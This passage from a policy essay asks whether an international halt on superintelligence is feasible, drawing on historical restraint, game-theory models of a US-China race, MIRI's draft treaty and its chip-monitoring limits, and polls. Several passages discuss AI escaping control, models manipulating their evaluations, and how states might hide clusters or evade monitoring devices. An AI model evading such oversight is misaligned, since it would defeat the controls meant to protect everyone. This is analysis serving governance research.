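| Biological weapons | Moderate, for some states | Since the treaty of 1972 | The secret Soviet programme |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Since December 2024 | Nobody can make them yet |

One form of geoengineering would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It would cost an estimated $1–10 billion a year, and AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the benefit to a large country at tens of billions of dollars a year or more, so a single large country might profit even if it paid the full cost. No large country has done it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. Most climate scientists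 oppose that research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. The taboo on writing about geoengineering was weaker. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

Challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa suggests that regulators can turn down such large benefits partly because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for rejecting something that would have gone well. He also thinks a drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have lost its standing in medicine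 and perhaps gone out of business.

The bans on human cloning are weak evidence that AI can be restrained. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That restraint has lasted almost thirty years, but it has hardly been tested. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded simply because so few people want a clone.

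In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No clinic is known to have offered the procedure commercially since. One person was enough to end complete abstention, but the norm against creating gene-edited babies survived and may have become stronger. If someone broke a norm against building superintelligence, there might be no chance to restore it.

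States had more reason to want biological weapons, though an infection can spread back to the country that releases it, and the strongest states already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling them. No country now openly has a programme, and Heninger counts the treaties and the taboo among the strongest against any weapon. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept developing the weapons on a large scale for nearly two decades. Western governments learned much of what they knew from a scientist who defected in 1989. The treaty probably reduced the number of countries with such weapons, but the Soviet case shows that a government can sign an agreement and break it from the start, for years, without anyone being able to prove it.

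Mirror bacteria are the most encouraging case in one respect, because scientists warned about them before anyone could make them. But only two years have passed since the warning, and hardly anyone wants the living organism itself. Scientists' restraint won't really be tested until a laboratory can create one.

Maas gives a much longer list. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. In a later comment, Maas put the number of candidate cases at about 160, many of which needed much more analysis.

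### How far the record carries over to AI

These lists leave out some cases of restraint and probably include others that don't belong. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but barely remember weapons that nobody built. When a state gives up a technology because of its risks, people may later assume that it would never have worked. Both mistakes make restraint look rarer than it was.

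But researchers looking for restraint also count some doubtful cases. Maas includes the decline of electric cars in the early 1900s, which he attributes to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Sandberg warns that two popular examples, China's bans on sea trade and an Ottoman ban on printing, are historically disputed. And because AI Impacts chose its cases for the restraint they contain, they show that restraint is possible but not how often people resist a valuable technology. Estimating that would require a list of tempting technologies drawn up without knowing which ones people built, and none of this work includes one.

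It is easier to judge how long restraint lasted. Heninger says that most of the evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years, with much less for a pause of a thousand. Even fifty years may be an overestimate in some cases. He asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, but admits in a note that he is counting from the start of construction on one plant to the completion of another. Construction of the later plant began in 2013, so the gap between starts was 35 years. That is still a long time for AI. A delay of that length would be strong evidence against the claim that the rewards are too great to refuse, but not against the completion conjecture.

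None of the bans Sandberg reviews was completely effective, but he concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in hard-to-monitor places, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI currently needs enormous facilities, which would make a ban easier, but a great many people want it and no single body could stop it.

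The precedents differ from AI most in their commercial value. Geoengineering and faster vaccines would have been worth trillions, but mostly to the public. Korzekwa thinks the temptation for any one actor may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases demonstrate strong resistance. He expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could have captured that of geoengineering or nuclear power. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies sell improvements as they make them, and the income helps pay for further ones.

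Companies that agreed not to build superintelligence could still sell less capable systems, so they would give up only the extra value of superintelligence. But if investors have bought shares expecting superintelligence, the companies might find even that very hard to give up.

The vaccine makers may come closest to today's AI companies. They were racing to release a product the whole world wanted, and a challenge trial could have put any of them ahead. None ran one in time, and none had to worry much that a competitor would, because they faced similar rules and expected regulators to enforce them. The pressure came from countries with different rules. Heninger notes that Russia and China relaxed some requirements and approved vaccines before Western countries did. Those vaccines turned out to be less effective, so Russia and China gained less than they had hoped from being first, and Western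 regulators had little reason to regret waiting. The first country to build superintelligence might gain far more than the first to approve a vaccine, or it might lose control of what it built.

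## Whether rivals can leave the race

No regulator has authority over the United States and China as regulators had over the vaccine makers, so each country has to consider what the other will do if it stops. People usually assume the other will continue and win, which would make stopping foolish. Whether they are right depends on which of two games the rivals are playing.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. Each cell in the table below lists country A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

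| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3.

In a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

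| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better by racing if B races, but if B holds back, racing would leave A 8 points worse off than if it also held back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here because neither country can gain by changing its choice alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country that was certain its rival had stopped would still want to carry on. Halting is against its self-interest, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, the same country would want to stop too, so the only difficulty is coordinating the halt. With the numbers in the second table, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is more than one in nine.

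So the thing to find out is what a country would gain by racing against a rival that had already stopped.

### Where the models began

Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster gives every team a payoff of zero.

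Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and losing is also worth zero. If both choose full safety, A wins. But B can overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, A can respond by cutting its own, and they can go on like this until B has no safety left to cut. B's score is then 0.5, and A can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to about 0.1, which means it wins with a 90% chance of disaster.

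This model explains well why competitors cut corners, but not whether they could stop, because every team in it builds and chooses only how carefully. In the model, disaster is also no worse for a team than losing to a bitter enemy, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to be careful. In a later model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), only the careless developer bears the risk, which might be realistic for a faulty product but not for a superintelligence that escapes control.

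### Opposing readings of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, gave two countries a choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost from the added danger. Despite the title, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when

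(rise in the chance of being first) × (value of being first − value of being second) > shared cost

and a trust dilemma when the shared cost is larger. For example, suppose accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and that being first is worth 10 and being second 2. Accelerating then gains 0.25 × 8, or 2 points. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race. If it is 3, they can both hold back, provided each expects the other to.

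Abraham and colleagues also considered a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn income from lesser AI in the meantime. This income matters most until AGI is close, when the final prize and danger outweigh it. If faster developers earn more in every round, as AI companies that sell each improvement plausibly do, two countries might therefore keep accelerating for years towards a prize that neither thinks is worth the risk.

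The report concludes that countries will have reasons to accelerate until they share an understanding of the danger and have ways to coordinate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, similarly found that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue more firmly that the race is a trust dilemma. The second table above uses their payoffs. They start from the assumptions of racing's advocates, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. If so, the dangers of racing grow with the size of that advantage. A rival would have good reason to attack a superintelligence project before it was finished. A system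 that could overpower a nuclear state would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. And whoever did control it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature as easily as a foreign army.

This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to race because the prize is decisive. But it shows that racing is dangerous, and a dangerous gamble can still be worth taking if the prize is large enough. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the dangers, so their payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone illustrate their conclusion rather than support it.

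Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, move from one game to the other in steps, which makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. They start with the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, which represents the view of people who favour racing, and then revise the payoffs three times. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
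|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

The first revision makes a mutual race look worse but leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Warnings about an AI race often have this weakness. A country can accept that a mutual race would be a disaster and still want to race, because it compares racing with its alternatives, given what its rival does.

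The second revision matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead would let a country dominate the others. They argue that catching up is often easier than leading, and that a rival might steal the leader's model because AI companies cannot currently keep out a determined state. A rival that feared defeat might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could create a larger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate anyone.

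The payoff for racing alone could have been lowered further, because a country that races alone can also lose control. The last revision is the most debatable. It raises the value of mutual restraint on the grounds that cooperation would reduce the risks and bring other benefits, but this assumes that the two countries could reach a working agreement.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, defends the opposite reading, and its contrast between AI and other risks is better than the one about missing knowledge. The post argues that overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas but become trust dilemmas as the damage mounts. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, and countries that meet year after year can punish cheats. With AGI, the temptation to defect never shrinks, because a lead may grow instead of running out, there may be only one decisive round, and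 a rival can't easily see how far ahead the leader is.

On this view, the difference between AI and climate change is political, because it lies in how hard it is to cooperate. The post also argues that racing has the highest payoff only if the winner keeps control, which racing makes less likely. If both governments came to believe this, they would have a way out, because the prisoner's dilemma would start to turn into a trust dilemma.

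### How bad losing control has to be

These readings disagree mainly about how the danger of losing control compares with the value of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on the comparison. Two states each choose to race or to pause. One of them then builds superintelligence, either safely or with catastrophic results for both. The model uses these quantities:

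- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so with *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *s* is the level of safety when racing. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. A pausing state has a safety level of 1.
- *σ* (sigma) is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability or speed decides who wins.
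- *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ* is the boost a state gets by racing against a pausing rival.

The 15% is a rough estimate of a risk that nobody can measure. It is based partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Depending on *C* and on how far ahead one state is, the rivals find themselves in one of four "worlds":

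- In Preemption, both race, and a mutual pause is not stable. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, both would pause if they expected the other to, and otherwise both race.
- In Safe Harmony, the danger is so great that both pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

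Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and *σ* is 0.1. Then *B* is 0.15/0.1, or 1.5. In the model, a racing state is e^1.5, or about 4.48, times as likely to win as a pausing rival, so it has an 81.76% chance of winning. Multiplying by the 85% chance of safety and the 15% chance of catastrophe gives the following results for one of the states.

| What the state does | Chance that it wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
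|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and its rival pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Races, and its rival pauses | 69.49% | 12.26% |
| Pauses, and its rival races | 18.24% | 12.26% |
| Races, and its rival races | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.49 percentage points to the state's chance of winning safely and 12.26 points to the chance of catastrophe. Pausing is better when the added danger outweighs the added chance of winning, that is, when *C* is more than 19.49/12.26, or about 1.6.

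If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of winning safely by 24.26 percentage points. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 2.74 points, because the rival will probably win and is cutting corners. Pausing is then better only when *C* is more than 24.26/2.74, or about 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues' general formulas give the same answers. For equally capable states, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival when

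*C* > *W*(1 − e^−*B*) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1

and the best reply to a racing rival when

*C* > *sW*(e^*B* − 1) / 2(1 − *s*) − 1.

With the numbers above, the right-hand sides are 2.59 − 1 and 9.86 − 1, or about 1.6 and 8.9. If the loser still gets 0.3, the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, which multiplies the terms before the subtraction by 0.7. The thresholds become 1.81 − 1 and 6.91 − 1, or about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of superintelligence with the loser would therefore make a pause easier to keep.

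Doubling the uncertainty, *σ*, to 0.2 also helps. It lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because corner-cutting no longer makes victory so likely. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, the threshold against a pausing rival would fall to about 0.6, but the threshold against a racing rival would rise to about 21. The second threshold would rise because, in this model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed, so a careful state has even less chance of beating a reckless one.

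With the original numbers, equally matched states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and in a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will, but at *C* = 5 about 20% is enough. Evidence that losing control would be very bad can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust.

The outcome changes if one state has a clear lead, such as an 88% chance of winning when both states behave alike, and the other numbers stay the same. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which is Subversion. Above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. A leader that fears being overtaken may therefore be freer to pause than it thinks.

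### Pausing in the model is not abstention

When both states pause in this model, their chances of winning safely add up to 100%, so one of them still builds superintelligence, and it is certain to be safe. "Pausing" here therefore means building carefully, on the assumption that care guarantees safety. On the view that contrasts AI with other risks, nobody knows how to achieve that safety. The result shows that two states might both prefer a careful project to a reckless one, but not that they would agree to build nothing.

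The results change if pausing states build nothing. Suppose a state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as an even chance of winning safely. A state that broke the halt would face no competition, so it would have an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe. Breaking the halt is worthwhile when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, or when *C* is below about 2.3 rather than 1.6. If the state values a world without superintelligence at 0.8, the threshold drops to about 0.3, so how easily a state can give up superintelligence depends a good deal on how content it is without it.

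In this version, abstaining alone is never worthwhile against a rival that races regardless, however large *C* is. The rival's system carries the same 15% risk whether or not the other state competes, so abstaining gives up the chance of winning without making anyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" of this kind, in which fear of coming second leads players to race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This reasoning seems right for a rival that nobody can influence, but it is a bad reason to assume that a rival can't be influenced.

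*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, models abstention directly. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and both get zero. If anyone builds, there is some chance of doom. The game becomes a trust dilemma once that chance exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + badness of doom).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to be above 50% for leaving the race to make sense. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, so the post argues that cooperation with China should be possible by the standards of some of the people running the race.

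This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because no state can lose to a rival with superintelligence if nobody builds it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause still leaves a loser, so a state that fears losing has a reason to cut corners even when its rival is careful. A halt that applied to everyone would remove that reason, which gives abstention an advantage over an agreement to build carefully.

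### The case for racing

The case for racing is strongest when it assumes a rival who will not stop. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who is quoted in the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ash writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Ash argues that a country can't retaliate by suddenly building its own superintelligence once its enemy has one, and that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce.

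Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest version of the argument for racing in 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that he feared superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Past tyrannies have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or change sides, and a ruler with obedient AI might need neither. Aschenbrenner also saw racing as a way to be careful, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use some of its lead to work on alignment and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

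Simple arithmetic supports him. The models above give both sides the same level of safety. Suppose instead that an American system would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one 30%, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. The overall risk is then 22.5%, but it rises to 30% if the United States drops out and China carries on. Someone who cares only about human survival would want the more careful country to race.

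Fear of an authoritarian victory also lowers *C*. Because Roussel and colleagues measure outcomes against a safe win, a state that thinks defeat would be half as bad as losing control has a *C* of only 1 when the winner takes everything. That is below the first threshold, 1.6, so the state is in the prisoner's dilemma. A *C* of 1.6 corresponds to defeat being about 39% as bad as losing control. People who judge permanent totalitarian rule to be nearly as bad as extinction aren't making a game-theory mistake when they want to race a rival who is also building.

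Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a state interested only in its own survival builds superintelligence. The United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control if it built superintelligence, and a 20% chance of China building it if the United States held back. It regards Chinese domination as being as bad as losing control, so it builds.

In the same example, the case for racing depends on how likely China is to build superintelligence, and American behaviour affects that likelihood. If an agreement could reduce it from 20% to 5%, the United States would be safer holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race. They think no real opponent is like that, and that racing can lead a rival to start.

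There is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it were trying to get there first. They also cite research that traces the story of a Chinese race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. The US government has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were in a race for survival. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme, and Chinese plans could change quickly. But it is hard to justify a 15% risk of catastrophe by the need to beat China when China may not be racing.

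The argument that the United States should race because it would be more careful is also weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States, and then both countries would race in the name of safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In a close race, neither country would have enough of a lead to take time for safety work. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China watches the United States approach a decisive advantage without attacking, and then accepts American terms.

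Fear of totalitarian rule isn't clearly a reason to favour an American superintelligence either. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. Someone who fears permanent tyranny has reason to worry about any government with such a system, though it is reasonable to worry more about one that is already authoritarian.

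Still, if a rival really would carry on, fear of defeat is a good reason not to stop alone. If both sides would abstain, that fear instead raises how much they need to trust each other. In the LessWrong post's model, with a 20% chance of doom, winning worth 1 and doom worth −9, a state that values losing at −1 should abstain when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If it values losing at −5, it needs to be 71% confident. The threat of an authoritarian victory is therefore a strong argument for *verification* (checking that others keep an agreement), but a much weaker argument against having an agreement.

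### What the models leave out

Governments act on the *C* they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived *C* has been rising since 2023. They cite an open letter from that year, polls in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the new AI safety institutes. This is decent evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that any government puts *C* above 1.6. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

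The two governments may also disagree about *C*. Suppose equally matched states are in the situation above, and one puts *C* at 1 while the other puts it at 5. The unworried state races regardless. The worried one would have joined a mutual pause, but its estimate is below the 8.9 threshold for pausing alone, so it races as well.

All the numbers here are for two players. That is a reasonable simplification today, since few countries have the chips and researchers to compete, but more may acquire them. With five rivals, each independently 90% likely to keep to a halt, the chance that all five would do so is only about 59%, so a country might trust each rival and still doubt that all of them would comply.

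Roussel and colleagues also have each state choose once, and the race ends when somebody wins. Real governments can stop for a while, watch each other and start again. That might make a halt easier to begin, because a country risks less by stopping for a few months than by stopping for good, and it can resume if its rival cheats. But a government might pause only until it thought a sudden sprint would win. And even after one state wins, a losing state might go on to build its own uncontrolled superintelligence.

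The most important simplification may be treating a state as a single person who wants what is best for the country. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, so a government may favour quick gains over the long-term national interest. Companies would also lose a great deal of income in a halt. One commenter on the LessWrong post adds that an ageing leader might see superintelligence as a chance to avoid dying. A halt could then be in both countries' interests and still be rejected, because the people deciding would personally gain more from the race than their countries would.

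## What a halt lacks: political will or means of enforcement

A halt could serve both countries and still fail because their leaders don't want one. Leaders who did want one would need a way to check that nobody was building superintelligence in secret, and to stop anyone who was. Some people who lobby governments about AI argue that the existing means of doing both are good enough to start with, and that the world mainly lacks political will. They point out that AI companies don't even follow the safety practices they know about, so a shortage of ideas can't be the main problem.

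If a halt lacks only political will, AI is much like nuclear war and climate change, when those are described as problems that people know how to solve but won't. If a halt also lacks means of enforcement, this political remedy requires solving a technical problem too.

### A draft agreement

One of the most detailed plans for a halt is the draft treaty that MIRI's governance researchers published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and recruit as many other countries as they could. Members would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, restrict some research and act against countries that stayed outside.

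The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

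To enforce the limits, the coalition would watch the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. The coalition would also follow new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for training AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

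An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, a cluster at the cap of sixteen would need about two weeks to reach the approval threshold of 10²² operations, and about four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴. So a small hidden cluster could easily evade the approval rule, but it would struggle to break the ban.

Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Engineers hope to build chips with tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are used, but this work is at an early stage. MIRI thinks owners could get round such devices if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, for example by never installing the necessary software.

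The limits on research are the most unusual part of the draft. The coalition would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. MIRI's researchers accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think these limits could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Developers of medium-sized models would have to use approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

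Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the machines that make them, then sanctions. If one of them still tried to build superintelligence, coalition members could use other means, which MIRI leaves unspecified, "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the effort. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have roughly two years to bring in all the others or cut off their chip supply.

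Enforcing a halt seems achievable against most countries, since hardly any could build a frontier data centre if the United States and China both opposed it. It is much less clear what anyone could do if either of them openly broke the agreement. The other could resume its own work or threaten force, and the agreement would probably end either way.

### How better algorithms weaken a halt

AI improves because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. A limit on chips restrains only the first. According to MIRI, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. For a training run of fixed length, the number of chips needed falls at the same rate:

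chips needed after *t* years = chips needed today / 3^*t*

Suppose that a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips today.

| Years from now | Chips needed for the same system |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,333 |
| 2 | 11,111 |
| 3 | 3,704 |
| 4 | 1,235 |
| 5 | 412 |

A cluster of 100,000 chips fills an enormous building and uses as much electricity as a city, while about 410 chips would fit in a large room. After eight years the number of chips would be about 15, few enough that the draft would let anyone own them without monitoring.

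The training limits would go out of date in the same way. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which currently would need no approval, could produce a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and searching for smaller clusters. Eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI doubts anyone could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try.

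The limits on research are meant to keep dangerous clusters from becoming too small for inspectors to find. If the limits slowed progress in algorithms from threefold a year to 1.3-fold, a cluster would still need about 27,000 chips to be dangerous after five years, and inspectors could find one that large.

Progress also comes in sudden jumps that an average doesn't show. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. Ordinary progress would take nearly two years to achieve the same reduction. A similar discovery during a halt could make inspectors' limits obsolete with little warning. An approach other than present-day neural networks might need far fewer chips from the start.

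MIRI judged in 2025 that its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. It warned that the agreement might stop being sufficient, particularly if developers had already built AI that could do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would take much more intrusive inspections. A year later, Amodei and others at the leading companies say that AI is already speeding up its own development. A halt therefore becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. The claim that only political will is missing may be roughly right in 2026, but it could be wrong by 2030 if nothing changes.

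### Ordinary engineering or open science

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for people to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories probably think the existing tools are inadequate.

However, limiting the pace of AI development requires more precise monitoring than halting it. Inspectors enforcing a halt have to establish that nobody is carrying out large training runs, while those enforcing a limit have to measure how fast AI is improving inside companies, and nobody has a very good measure of that. A government that wanted a halt could therefore start with cruder monitoring tools than the employees were asking for.

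Some missing pieces of a halt are much harder to supply than others. Finding chips and guarding buildings takes money, staff and legal powers, but the methods are familiar. The devices for monitoring chips still need development, and they are hard to engineer because they have to survive attack by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. But engineers can ask another team to break the device, see how it fails and build a better one, and a failure in testing harms nobody. Meanwhile, inspectors can do the same job in person, though MIRI concedes that inspections might leak sensitive information, which matters a lot to companies and armed forces.

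Monitoring chips is closer to an engineering task, like building a good lock, than to an open scientific problem like alignment. Alignment researchers also may not get a second try with a superintelligence, and they have no cruder method to use in the meantime.

The limits on research fit neither description. Mathematical ideas leave no trace that a satellite could photograph, and a few people might make an important discovery with little equipment. The consultants of 1946 similarly worried that inspectors couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on an unknown principle. More engineering won't remove this difficulty. Governments might slow research a great deal by closing laboratories, cutting funding and prosecuting offenders, but they could never be sure that it had stopped.

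Governments may not need to be certain that others are complying with a halt. Shlomit Wagman, former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she argues that an agreement can work if cheating is likely enough to be noticed, and its consequences serious enough, that it isn't worth the risk.

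The prisoner's dilemma described earlier gives a sense of how good the inspectors would have to be. A country gets 3 if both sides hold back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and the other side then goes back to racing. Cheating is worth

4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

which is less than 3 whenever *p* is above 50%. If sanctions also reduced a caught cheat's payoff from 2 to 0, a 25% chance of detection would be enough. Inspectors could miss most violations and still make cheating unattractive.

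This works only if inspectors catch a cheating country before it finishes the system. Courts can imprison money launderers years after the crime, but nobody could punish a country that had a working superintelligence, and if the country had lost control of it, there might be nobody left to do so. The need for early detection is a reason to set the limits well below the danger level, as MIRI proposes, so that a country would have to break the rules for a long time before reaching that level.

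Instead of a halt, Wagman wants the two governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models getting better at manipulating their evaluations. If a warning sign appeared and safeguards had fallen behind, particular kinds of development would slow or pause. Governments might accept this more easily than a halt because they give up nothing when they sign. But they would later have to agree that a warning sign had appeared, when one of them might be ahead.

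### What Americans tell pollsters

Most of the available evidence about public opinion comes from the United States. The polls in the table, from YouGov, the Future of Life Institute, Quinnipiac University and AP-NORC, all surveyed American adults.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2024 and June 2025 | AI's effect on society | The share expecting a negative effect rose from 34% to 47% |
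| YouGov, June 2025 | AI causing human extinction | 43% concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 (2,000 adults) | Whether to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |

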